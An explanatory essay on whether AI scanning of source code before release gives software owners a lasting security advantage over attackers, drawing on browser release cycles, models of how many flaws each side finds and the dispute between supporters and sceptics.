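# Scanning source code with AI before release: does it give defenders a lasting head start?

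## From source code to installed software: who sees what, and when

Pre-release security scanning is the search for vulnerabilities in a program's source code before the program reaches its users. A vulnerability is a flaw in design or coding that someone can use to attack the program or its users, and an exploit is the input or code that carries out the attack. Software companies have long looked for such flaws with human reviewers and automatic tools. In 2026, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, began to find them in large numbers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* and Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) both describe AI systems that found hundreds of security bugs in web browsers.

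The owner of a program, the company or project that writes it and decides when to release it, has the code before anyone else can run it. If scanning is cheap and thorough, the owner might remove most flaws before an attacker has anything to attack. The value of this head start depends on who can see the code and when, so it differs a good deal between a phone app, an open-source browser and a website.

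### One missing check, from keyboard to user

Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C++ that other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine code that runs on the user's computer. People can read a binary only slowly and with special tools.

Suppose a developer adds captions to a photo viewer. Each photo file contains the caption's length, followed by the caption itself. The new code reserves space for 256 characters and copies in the number given by that length, but the developer forgets to check that they will fit. Ordinary photos work, but a 5,000-character caption makes the viewer write past the end of the reserved space, over whatever else is in memory there. Often the viewer just crashes, but a skilled attacker may be able to craft the caption so that the viewer carries out the attacker's instructions. The missing check is easier to notice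 in the source code, where it would be a line next to the copying step, than in the binary, where it would be one comparison among millions of unlabelled instructions.

Only the developer can see the code while it sits on their machine. Colleagues see it once the developer submits a commit, a recorded change to the project's shared source code. Another programmer reviews the change, automated tests run on it, and the project's owners can also run an AI scanner. GitHub, a code-hosting company, made one generally available in October 2026 for pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting review (*AI Scan for pull requests generally available*, 2026). A warning about the missing check would appear alongside the change, but the scanner's findings are advisory, so the developer could still merge it. The scanner skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a project from which outside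 volunteers usually contribute. Google scans changes to Chrome automatically before they enter the shared code, because scans of the whole codebase cannot keep pace with developers' changes.

New Firefox code then takes weeks to reach ordinary users, according to Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*. It first goes into a test version called Nightly, which Mozilla rebuilds every 12 hours. Every two weeks the accumulated changes move to Beta, a version for developers and early adopters, where they stay for two more weeks. Mozilla then builds a release candidate on a Thursday, sends the finished version to 25% of ordinary users the following Tuesday, and sends it to the rest two days later. On this schedule the pre-release window, the time between writing code and shipping it to ordinary users in a stable release, lasts about 19 to 33 days from when the code enters the main branch. Urgent changes can ship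 sooner. Chrome moved to a similar two-week cycle with version 153 on September 8, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle*. Faster cycles bring fixes to users sooner but leave less time to scan new code before it ships.

The window doesn't always end when the software is released, because developers often ship new code switched off. If the caption feature is disabled by a setting, the missing check is on millions of machines but endangers almost nobody. Chromium's *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility*, part of the rules for the open-source project Chrome is built on, classifies such a flaw as having no security impact. That classification no longer applies once the feature is on for even 1% of users.

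Suppose nobody notices the flaw and the viewer ships. A researcher later reports it, and the developer adds the missing line. The fix then has to go through the same steps as the original code, but quickly. Google says triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days for Chrome, after which the browser downloads the new version in the background. The user remains exposed until the browser restarts, and Google says that wait may be a significant part of the remaining risk.

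Outsiders learn something at each of these steps, but how much depends on the kind of software. This table shows what they can see. The owner can see everything in every row.

| Stage | Closed product | Open-source project | Hosted web service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Commit, review, automated tests | Nothing | The changed source, often the review and test results too | Nothing |
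| Beta | The binary, if the beta is open to the public | Source and binary | Behaviour of the site, for users in a trial |
| Stable release | The binary | Source and binary | Behaviour of the live site, and any scripts it sends to browsers |
| Fix committed | Nothing | The source of the fix | Nothing |
| Update published | Old and new binaries, release notes | Old and new binaries, release notes, source | Perhaps a change in behaviour |
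| Installation | Sometimes, which machines still run the old version | Sometimes, which machines still run the old version | No such step: the owner replaces the program on its own servers |

An attacker starts with the same view as any other outsider but studies it more closely. With the closed-source photo viewer, the attacker can take apart the binary that every customer receives, or compare it with last month's version. With a hosted service, neither source nor binary leaves the owner's servers, but the attacker can still upload photos with strange captions and study the error messages. An attacker who stole the source would have the owner's view in every row.

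Release notes give limited detail about security flaws. When Google (2026) released Chrome 152 in August, its announcement gave the number of security fixes as 327, linked to a log of changes, and described some of the flaws in one line each, with the type of error and the component affected. Google may keep the detailed reports private until most users have the fix.

### Names for the same flaw at different ages

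If an attacker finds the missing check before a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the owner has had zero days to prepare. Once the owner has published the extra line but some users haven't installed it, the flaw is called an n-day, where n is the number of days since the fix became public. An n-day is easier to exploit because attackers can use the fix to find the mistake.

Writers define "zero-day" and "N-day" differently. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if somebody exploited it maliciously before a patch was public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, applies the term to any vulnerability that nobody had discovered before. A missing check that a friendly scanner finds first, and that is patched before anyone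 exploits it, would therefore appear in Anthropic's count but not in Google's, so the two counts aren't comparable. Mozilla told Firefox developers in an email that it typically uses "N-day" for a fix that is already in the public development code but has not yet reached the release version. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it.

In the week after the developer commits the caption code, the missing check is a regression, a flaw that a recent change introduced into a program that worked before. If it ships and nobody reports it for ten years, it is a latent bug. Chromium's rules depend on catching flaws while they are still regressions. The project labels each vulnerability by the earliest release channel that contains it. A high- or medium-severity regression that has not reached the stable version blocks the stable release, and a critical one also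 blocks the beta.

Some flaws fit neither term neatly. The caption code, for example, might never have checked lengths because another part of the viewer always trimmed captions to 256 characters. Years later, somebody might delete the trimming as redundant. The old code was harmless until then, and the new change looks harmless by itself. Google calls this situation a "latent security issue", using the term more narrowly than usual. A real case occurred in FFmpeg, a video library that most large video services rely on. As Carlini and colleagues reconstruct it, a programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability that went undetected through sixteen years of testing. A reviewer who looked only at the lines changed in 2010 would have had trouble spotting it.

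### How an AI bug finder works

A language model on its own only produces text. To hunt for bugs, it needs an agent scaffold, software that gives it tools such as a debugger and carries out the actions it chooses. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple scaffold. They put the program and its source code into a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access, and prompt the model with a paragraph that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, and a file that takes in raw data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then search different files in parallel, starting with the highest-rated.

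In the photo viewer, the file that reads photos would rank near the top. A search there would go roughly like this:

1. The model reads the caption code and guesses that an over-long caption will overrun the space.
2. It writes a test input, here a photo with a caption of 5,000 characters.
3. It runs the viewer on that photo and reads what happens.
4. If the viewer opens the photo normally, perhaps because some earlier step rejected the caption, the model revises its guess or the photo and tries again.
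5. If the viewer fails, and fails again on a repeat, the model writes a report with the photo attached and the steps to reproduce the failure.

Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, saw the same cycle of trial and revision when it used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. In Anthropic's set-up, a fresh copy of the model then receives the bug report and judges whether the bug is real and matters. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), an industry body, recommends separating the search for flaws from their validation because, in its experience, an agent that does both in the same step often dismisses real flaws. It also advises running the model repeatedly, since the same model can miss a flaw in one run and find it in another run on the same code.

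Running the program to test suspected bugs made these systems usable. In early experiments, the model only read code and gave an opinion. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from Georgetown University's CSET, recounts that these approaches suffered from hallucination (plausible but unfounded claims) and a weak grasp of how control passes through a complicated program. Mozilla tried this approach on high-risk Firefox code with models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 and found too many false positives to scale it up. An engineer needs a good deal of time to refute a false report that took almost no effort to generate. When a report comes with a photo that crashes the viewer on the engineer's own machine, the engineer can quickly confirm that the bug is real.

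AddressSanitizer can automatically confirm errors like the missing length check. It builds extra checks into a test version of a program, so that the program halts when it accesses memory outside its proper bounds and prints where this happened. Carlini and colleagues say it separates real bugs from hallucinations perfectly. They had sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with an earlier model, and all of them were real.

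That record is impressive, but it comes from the class of flaw that is easiest to check. If the photo viewer's website let one customer open another's private album, nothing would crash and AddressSanitizer would report nothing. Somebody would first have to define what counts as a failure. Running the code also doesn't account for the whole improvement. Mozilla credits both more capable models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their output, and the two arrived within months of each other.

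A strict filter can also discard real flaws, because a model may guess correctly that the check is missing but fail to build a photo that triggers the crash. OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment, and OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the scanner's false positives fell by more than half. Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* reports that the scanner still logs the findings that fail the test, so that developers can check them for real flaws.

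### Seeing more and acting earlier

An attacker with the source and a comparable model can run the same scanning loop, so any lasting advantage for the owner has to come from the owner's position. People often conflate two claims about that position, that the owner can read source others cannot and that the owner can act earlier, by removing a flaw before ordinary users run the code.

When a new feature is part of a closed product, as the caption code is, its source exists only inside the company, and attackers have neither source to read nor a program to test until the first public build. A hosted service is in much the same position before launch. After launch, the company still keeps the source and binary private, but attackers can probe the live site from the first day.

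An open-source project has only the second advantage. Once the caption code enters the public repository, anyone can run a model over it and find the missing check the same day. But for the next few weeks only people on test versions run that code, so anyone who finds the flaw has few targets and the project can still fix it. Firefox's rules reflect this. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* requires special permission before a fix enters the public code if it addresses an especially dangerous class of flaw, which lets a malicious page break into the browser's most privileged process, but it requires no such permission for a recent regression that has shipped only in Nightly.

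Attackers may have the head start on old code in a closed product. If the viewer shipped without the check eight years ago, its owner can still read the source far more easily than anyone outside, but attackers have had the binary all that time, and some may have found the flaw long ago. A scan today can still help, but it comes eight years after release.

Open-source owners do keep their lists of known flaws private. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* tells developers to keep everything about a security bug private except its number, usually for six months and a couple of releases. Chromium opens its reports to the public 30 days after the fix, but before then shares them with companies that build their own products on its code. The fix itself can't be kept secret because it goes into the public source code like any other commit. Outsiders watch for such commits, and Mozilla's *Security Bug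 Life Cycle* mentions documented cases involving Firefox. Mozilla used to disguise its fixes to slow these outsiders down. It now assumes that AI tools can work back from most fixes to the flaw, and relies mainly on shipping updates quickly.

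## The case that scanning before release favours defenders

Once a flawed program has shipped, its owner has to get a fix to users before attackers exploit the flaw. Removing the flaw before release avoids that race. The Big Sleep team at Google Project Zero, which uses an AI agent to hunt for vulnerabilities, wrote in 2024 that for such flaws "there's no scope for attackers to compete". Its agent had just found an exploitable flaw in the database engine SQLite before the flaw reached an official release. The team hoped that such work would give defenders an "asymmetric advantage". But it called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail.

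By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues expected that defenders would, in the long run, use AI models to "fix bugs before new code ever ships". They cite fuzzing as a precedent. Large-scale fuzzing did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared when it began, but it has since become a standard part of how important open-source projects protect themselves.

Supporters of this view each make part of the argument. Put together, it has six premises:

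1. A program has a limited number of exploitable flaws, and a flaw that the owner fixes is gone for good.
2. AI can find most of the flaws that attackers could find, at a price owners can afford.
3. The owner can scan before attackers can, often with a better view of the code.
4. The owner fixes what the scan finds before release. For flaws that have already shipped, the fix reaches users before attackers can do much with it.
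5. Enough of the risk lies in new code for a scan of new code to matter.
6. Owners actually run the scans.

If all six hold, attackers have less to find in each release, even with the same AI as the owner. Supporters argue mainly for the first three and mostly state the other three as conditions.

### Whether the flaws run out

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, said in an interview for Rosenblatt's *How AI can boost defenders* (2026) that once a defender fixes vulnerabilities, "they're gone forever". He expects developers to build AI bug finders into their compilers and other tools, and new code to be largely free of bugs. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron had described a similar future, which they labelled speculation, where finding and patching flaws becomes an automatic stage in building software.

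A fix is permanent only if no later change reintroduces the mistake. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the security training company PentesterLab, says a fixed bug stays gone if the fix has a proper test.

Eric Rescorla objected in 2004 that permanent fixes are worth little if the supply of flaws is practically endless. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) summarises his argument as saying that removing one bug from a dense population hardly changes it, and that finding a bug helps less if somebody else would have found it anyway.

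Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, argues in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that owners will soon be able to find them all. Fuzzers covered some parts of Firefox well and others badly, and elite researchers found many of the remaining bugs by reading the source, which took a lot of scarce expert time. An attacker could spend months of expert work on a single bug, but Mozilla would have had to spend it on the whole browser, so it settled for making attacks very expensive. By Holley's reasoning, if AI can find whatever an expert can, the owner can easily find the bugs that an attacker would spend months looking for.

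Holley's evidence is the hundreds of flaws that AI found in Firefox. Mozilla saw no type of vulnerability that humans can find and the model can't. It also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Holley takes this as a sign that future models won't uncover a large new set of flaws beyond human ability to find. The second inference is weaker than the first, because the model may have missed flaws that human researchers would also miss.

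Sistany reports that the computer scientist Adam Chlipala applies the point about cost to ordinary software. Most programs, Chlipala argues, were safe from expert attackers because they weren't worth an expert's time. Cheap AI removes that protection, but it also lets the owners of those programs scan them before release, which few could have afforded when it took human experts.

New code also adds new flaws. Holley concedes in a footnote that AI-written code could grow beyond what people can understand, and that bugs might then become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Andrew Lohn reached a related conclusion in 2025, quoted in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), that AI will probably bring "a larger number of more complex products to defend". So even if Firefox has a finite number of flaws on any given day, that number may not shrink from year to year.

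### What the owner has that attackers lack

In *Who Will AI Help More* (2023), the security writer Daniel Miessler argues that "context wins", meaning that whoever understands a target best will find its weaknesses fastest. This favours insiders, who know what their applications do and which parts matter. Miessler expected attackers to lead for three to five years, because AI could not yet take in how a whole company works, and the best-prepared defenders to lead after that. That would put the shift between mid-2026 and mid-2028, though Miessler admits this is a guess. Schneier endorsed the prediction in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (2025).

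Miessler was writing about defending entire organisations, including their networks, staff and policies, so the argument applies only partly to source code. A scanner needs little context to find a missing length check, but it can recognise a flaw like the exposed private album only with information about who is allowed to see what. The owner can give the scanner the design documents, while an outsider has to guess the rules. The owner's advantage is smaller in open-source projects, where the documents are often public too.

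Nyffenegger adds that owners can scan their code with the best available AI model, while teams that develop exploits for sale can't use it. These teams work in great secrecy, often on networks with no internet connection, so they can't send their work to an AI company's servers. They have to use models they can run themselves, which PentesterLab describes as always months behind the best. This describes one kind of attacker well, but others are less careful. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had stopped a criminal who was using Claude to automate entire attacks.

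The owner also has less to do than an attacker, who must find a flaw and then build a working exploit. The owner can repair code that merely looks fragile. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), Schneier called this a current advantage for defenders and expected it to shrink. It was already shrinking, because a newer model was much better at building exploits. When Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known Firefox flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, the next model they tried, succeeded 181 times. Scanning before release doesn't depend on this advantage, though, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that was fixed before the code shipped.

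### A release with 100 flaws

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a release would introduce 100 exploitable flaws, of which attackers would find 30, but the owner scans it first and removes 80. How many of the remaining flaws would attackers find?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give a formula for this kind of contest:

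flaws left to attackers = A × (N − D) / N

N is the total number of flaws, A the number attackers would find and D the number the owner finds. Here that gives 30 × 20 / 100, or 6. The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. On average, 24 of the attackers' 30 finds would then be among the 80 flaws the owner removed, and 6 among the 20 it missed. Other assumptions give very different answers:

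| Owner's scan | How the two sides' finds relate | Flaws attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not matter | 30 |
| Removes 80 | Independent | 6 |
| Removes 80 | Same tool, same flaws | Almost none |
| Removes 80 | Attackers find everything the owner missed | 20 |

The result depends mostly on the assumption about overlap. It ranges from almost none to 20 in the last three rows, even though the owner's scan is equally good in each. If the searches were independent, the result would reach 20 only if the owner removed about 33 flaws instead of 80. The last row is an extreme case, but attackers do search a program after the owner has removed everything the owner's scanner could detect, so a different or better scanner would have only the leftovers to find.

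Garfinkel and Dafoe mainly asked what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. If each side finds 10 of the 100, attackers are left with 9, because the owner has probably found only one of their 10. If each finds 50, attackers are left with 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Rescorla's pessimism fits the early part of this curve, where defenders find so few flaws that they rarely find one attackers also have. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI is moving the search for flaws from "sparse" to "dense" sampling. It expects defence to win in the long term, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches roll out slowly.

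The formula also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest, but in practice they do. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage only if owners could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

The formula also leaves out time. It counts a flaw that both sides find as harmless, whoever finds it first. This overstates the safety of a program already in use, because attackers may have found the flaw first. An owner who scans closed code before release always finds such flaws first, so the formula suits pre-release scanning better than the general case.

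Six flaws could still be enough for an attack, but attacks on well-protected software such as browsers usually need to chain several flaws together, for example one to take control of a web page's process and another to escape the sandbox around it. Nyffenegger points out that the owner only has to remove one flaw from such a chain to break it. Suppose the 100 flaws are spread at random over three layers of a browser, and an attack needs one flaw from each layer. Without a scan, attackers would have about ten to choose from in every layer. If they had only six in total, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one layer had none and the attack would fail. If the owner removed 95 flaws instead of 80, that chance would rise above 90%. The protection against chained attacks therefore comes mostly when the scan has removed nearly all the flaws.

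### Whether the same tool finds the same flaws

When people did most of the searching, attackers and defenders seldom found the same flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris in which the two sides' finds overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. The overlap may be low simply because defenders had found very few of the flaws, rather than because the two sides looked in different places. If they search independently, the share of attackers' finds that defenders have also made equals the share of all flaws that defenders have found.

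Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimised tools might overlap more in what they find than humans do, which would favour the defender. There is some sign of this with AI, since Carlini and colleagues give each copy of their model a different file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

Two scans with the same tool can find different vulnerabilities. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models looked for 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had previously discovered in real software. On average, a single pass found only 68% of what the same model found in four passes. An owner who scans once therefore leaves vulnerabilities that an attacker could find with the same tool.

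Running more passes and combining models both help find more vulnerabilities. Four passes by the strongest model found 65, while one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68 in total. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, about half the cost of the strongest model's four passes. These prices support the premise that owners can afford to scan, although attackers can afford them too. Because AI had already found all 95 vulnerabilities in the test, the results can't be used to estimate how many flaws no model would find.

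The defender's advantage also depends on which side has the better model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found three of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. An owner who scanned with GPT-5.5 would therefore leave three of the six for an attacker with Mythos Preview to find, while an owner who scanned with Mythos Preview would leave none of them for an attacker with GPT-5.5. Six bugs are too few to estimate how much the models' findings overlap in general. Still, the "almost none" in the worked example is realistic only if the owner's tools are at least as good as the attackers' and the owner runs them more than once.

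### Conditions that supporters attach

When Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, "assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". If the code's owner catches a flaw before release, they still have to fix it in time, but they don't have to push a patch out, because users never receive the flawed version.

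Sistany argues that users' exposure depends more on the share of known flaws fixed before a product ships than on the cost of finding or repairing them. Suppose the scan in the example finds 80 flaws, but the developers fix only 48 of them (60%) before release. If attackers and defenders search independently, attackers now find about 16 flaws instead of 6. The real figure might be worse, since Sistany expects developers to do the cheap fixes first and put off flaws in the program's basic design, which are often valuable to attackers.

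For software already in use, the defenders' advantage depends heavily on whether fixes can be delivered. Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) whether AI will favour offence or defence, and answer, "The defense eventually, probably". They are most confident about phones, web browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch and whose flaws are easy to verify. They are much less confident about cars, fridges and electrical transformers, whose owners rarely or never update the software. Large cloud platforms are harder to classify. Their owners can update them, but thousands of services interact, so a flaw that looks real in the code may be difficult to reproduce.

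In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier also distinguishes new software from old, and says that new software favours the defender. For the rest, he lists several unknowns, including how well AI will find flaws without the source code, how quickly it will produce reliable fixes and how soon customers will install them. In the Rosenblatt interview he said that attackers benefit more in the short term, because the old code is still vulnerable and they have no bureaucracy or procurement to slow them down. Miessler has also come to put more weight on defenders' bureaucracy, which a September 2026 note on the Miessler essay describes as the attackers' biggest advantage.

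## The case that the head start is small, leaks away or goes unused

Some sceptics argue that the head start is small because attackers see nearly as much of a program as its owner does, and nearly as early. Others accept that the owner has a real head start but argue that few owners use it. Secrecy and faster updates might preserve that head start, but they don't help an owner who never runs a scan.

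### How attackers catch up

An attacker needs to see only enough of a program to find a flaw or two worth exploiting, and anyone can read open-source code as soon as it enters the public repository. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, says that a few volunteers or underfunded developers often maintain projects that run on millions of systems. An attacker with a large budget for running AI models might come to know many small parts of such a project better than its maintainers, and might scan each new commit before they do.

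Closed source doesn't always stay private. Murphy and Stone mention Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that broke into private code repositories.

A published fix can also lead attackers to similar flaws that it doesn't remove. If the photo viewer's developer forgot to check the length of captions, an attacker who sees the fix will look for the same mistake in titles and place names. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing tool, that nobody was thought to have exploited. Within days, as Murphy and Stone recount, Chinese state hackers were attacking a similar flaw that had no patch.

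At least one company has stopped developing its software as open source because of AI-driven security threats. *Cal.com goes closed source* announced in April 2026 that the scheduling company would make the change after five years. Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, replied that AI can attack binaries and live interfaces without the source, according to BestHub. BestHub also cites a security executive's estimate that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones. Both could be right, in which case closing the source slows attackers without stopping them. It also does little to protect the code Cal.com had already published, since anyone may have kept a copy.

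### Anderson's symmetry result

Long before AI bug finders, Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under a standard model of software testing, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

In this model, testers tend to find the easiest flaws first. Ten minutes of testing might turn up a flaw that causes a failure about every ten minutes, and half an hour might turn up one that does so every 42 minutes. If the owner fixes each flaw on discovery, most of the survivors take longer to appear than the testing has lasted so far. In a large program with many flaws, further testing then finds them at a rate of about

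K / t

where t is the number of hours of testing so far and K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the total amount of testing halves the rate.

Now suppose that a flaw takes λ times as long to find without the source code. If the owner tests with the source and attackers have only the binary, attackers find flaws at a rate of K / (λt), so secrecy has slowed them by a factor of λ. But suppose the owner's testers had only the binary too. Their t hours of work would have achieved only as much as t/λ hours with the source, leaving more flaws behind. The attackers' rate would be

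(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

which is the same as if everybody had the source. The difficulty λ cancels out.

This symmetry does not hold when an owner scans source code before releasing only a binary, because the owner can test more easily than attackers can. Anderson thought this advantage would soon fade. A large company might have dozens of people test with the source for a year, but tens of thousands of outsiders would then test the binary. Even if testing were 100 times harder without the source (λ = 100), the outsiders would soon do most of the effective testing, and the insiders' early work would make little difference to the bugs that remained.

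AI could change those proportions. An owner can now run thousands of copies of a model on the source code without hiring thousands of testers. If that scan makes up most of the effective testing, the owner keeps the advantage of λ. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a 2005 follow-up, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. At λ = 4, hiding the source slows attackers as much as quadrupling the length of the owner's scan would.

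AI could also make binaries easier to search, which would shrink λ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cautioned that results from tests where AI reads source code don't reliably carry over to settings where it can't. If λ fell to 1, the owner would still benefit from having searched first, but each halving of the attackers' rate would take as much new testing as all the testing before it. This is gloomier than Holley's view, because flaws in Anderson's model get steadily rarer but don't run out within any practical amount of testing.

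The symmetry holds for programs with many independent flaws, which testers find at random and owners fix immediately. Anderson expected real software to break these conditions in many ways. Several of them matter for scanning before release:

| What breaks the symmetry | Anderson's example | What it means for scanning before release |
|---|---|---|
| One side moves faster | People can quickly check Linux's public source for a new type of flaw, but testing Windows takes longer | Whoever first uses a new AI model has a temporary advantage |
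| Flaws share a cause | Better compilers and processors may stop a whole class of memory errors | The owner can remove many flaws at once, but one public fix may lead attackers to the rest |
| Testers search differently | Software that one person has tested thoroughly shows new bugs when a second person tries it | A clean scan says little about what another tool would find |
| Attackers try harder | Evaluators paid by the vendor often find fewer flaws than hostile outsiders | The owner has to search as aggressively as an attacker would |
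| New code keeps arriving | Most bugs are in recently added code | Scanning each change is worthwhile, but public source also shows attackers which code is new |
| Owners delay fixes | IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported them | The owner can find a flaw first and still lose the head start |

### Owners who don't use it

Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organisations", which rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install fixes slowly. This neglect may have made financial sense for companies whose software wasn't worth an expert attacker's time, which Chlipala says is true of most programs. Cheap AI removes that protection without giving these companies a larger security budget or quicker decisions. Owners who saw no reason to spend on security before may not run even a cheap scan.

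The main example of an unused head start is the credit agency Equifax. Years before its 2017 breach, an audit found eight deficiencies in how the company handled patches and recommended automatic patching tools and a complete inventory of its systems. Equifax didn't follow the advice. Attackers then used a publicly known flaw in a forgotten web application to steal records on about 148 million Americans.

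Equifax failed to install somebody else's fix, so the case is better evidence of organisational inertia than of reluctance to scan code. Adding an AI scanner to code review is much easier than tracking down every old server, and Murphy and Stone themselves recommend it as an easy first step. A company that does nothing can also benefit when its suppliers scan their products.

Their position is close to that of people who support scanning before release. They think an owner's control over what code it puts into use is a crucial advantage, and they expect AI review to shift the balance towards defence in the long run. In August 2025 they considered the benefit still small, because most code in use had already been written and AI was worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. But an owner can scan old code without reworking it, and AI has since found flaws as old as the one in FFmpeg.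 The stronger part of their argument is that code already in use can no longer be scanned before release.

Even wealthy, capable owners have reasons to waste the head start. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues that it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" in markets where the first successful product tends to win. Anderson later described how Microsoft relaxed its standards as a release date approached, so that a serious bug could ship if testers found it at the last minute and it was hard to fix. Bugs that an AI scan finds the day before release could ship for the same reason.

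Defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, but Bengio and colleagues point out that AI security tools have no standard methods of quality assurance. An attacker can use an unreliable tool and discard its failures.

### When both sides use the same model

Anderson showed in a 2001 example how a defender could search far more than an attacker and still miss the flaw the attacker finds. Paddy, the attacker, tests Windows for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours of testing. Windows has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian will probably miss that bug because "different testers find different bugs". Anderson puts the chance that Brian has found it at 10%, though the numbers in the example give 1%.

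AI seems to have weakened that assumption. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer quoted by Willison (2026), said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Different people were now reporting the same bugs every day, which had "never happened before". The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret" in a message reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). Jeremy Stanley, who works on other open-source projects, was tempted to draw the same conclusion in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026).

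These duplicates show that researchers with popular tools find many of the same bugs. They are weaker evidence about what a secretive attacker with an unusual set-up would find, because that attacker's discoveries would never reach the list. The kernel documentation also gives no figure for how many AI-found bugs are duplicates.

When attackers and defenders find the same bugs, whoever searches first benefits. Linux is already in use, so an attacker may have found the same bug that a friendly researcher finds today, and keeping the report private achieves little. That is why the Linux maintainers gave up on secrecy. The owner of closed software that hasn't shipped can search before attackers do, so the same overlap is a good reason to scan early.

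The two sides may also miss the same flaws. *The Symmetry Problem* (Van der Baan, 2026) argues that AI tools for attack and defence learn from the same published vulnerabilities, so both are good at finding familiar types of flaw and poor at finding flaws in a program's own rules. For example, scanners on both sides could miss that the photo website lets one customer open another's private album, while a person who understands the site might notice. The album's owner is worse off than before if a clean AI scan led the company to stop paying human testers.

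Van der Baan cites a benchmark in which AI attack tools succeeded about 87% of the time on known vulnerabilities and about 13% under realistic, unfamiliar conditions, and attributes the gap to training data. Google's Big Sleep found only memory errors in 2024, which supports this explanation. But memory errors are also the easiest flaws to confirm automatically, so training data may not be the only cause. The owner's scanner may also miss fewer flaws than an attacker's, because the owner can give it the site's access rules.

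Later models can also find flaws that the owner's scan missed. The owner scans before release with the models available at the time, but attackers can search the same program years later with better ones.

### The points in dispute

Supporters and sceptics disagree mainly on seven questions:

1. How much does a search before release catch? Supporters expect AI to find most of what attackers could find, including flaws that human review and fuzzing missed. Sceptics expect it to leave plenty for a different tool or a determined person.
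2. How much of the risk lies in old code? If attackers mostly use flaws that shipped years ago, even a perfect scan of new code will take a long time to make much difference.
3. How much do open-source projects give away before release? Attackers can read new code and fixes in public, but they gain little if few people run the new code yet and fixes reach users quickly.
4. Once an update is out, do attackers work out what it fixed before users install it? The faster they do, the more an owner gains by removing flaws before release instead of patching them later.
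5. How much harder is it to find flaws in a binary than in source code? This is Anderson's λ, and the advantage of keeping source private depends on it.
6. What changes when somebody steals the source? A thief gets the owner's view of the code, but may get it only after the owner has scanned and fixed it.
7. How many owners scan their code before release, and do they fix what they find in time?

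## What security review before release achieved before AI

Owners could search their unreleased code for security flaws long before AI made it inexpensive. Microsoft did so on a very large scale and published figures on what followed.

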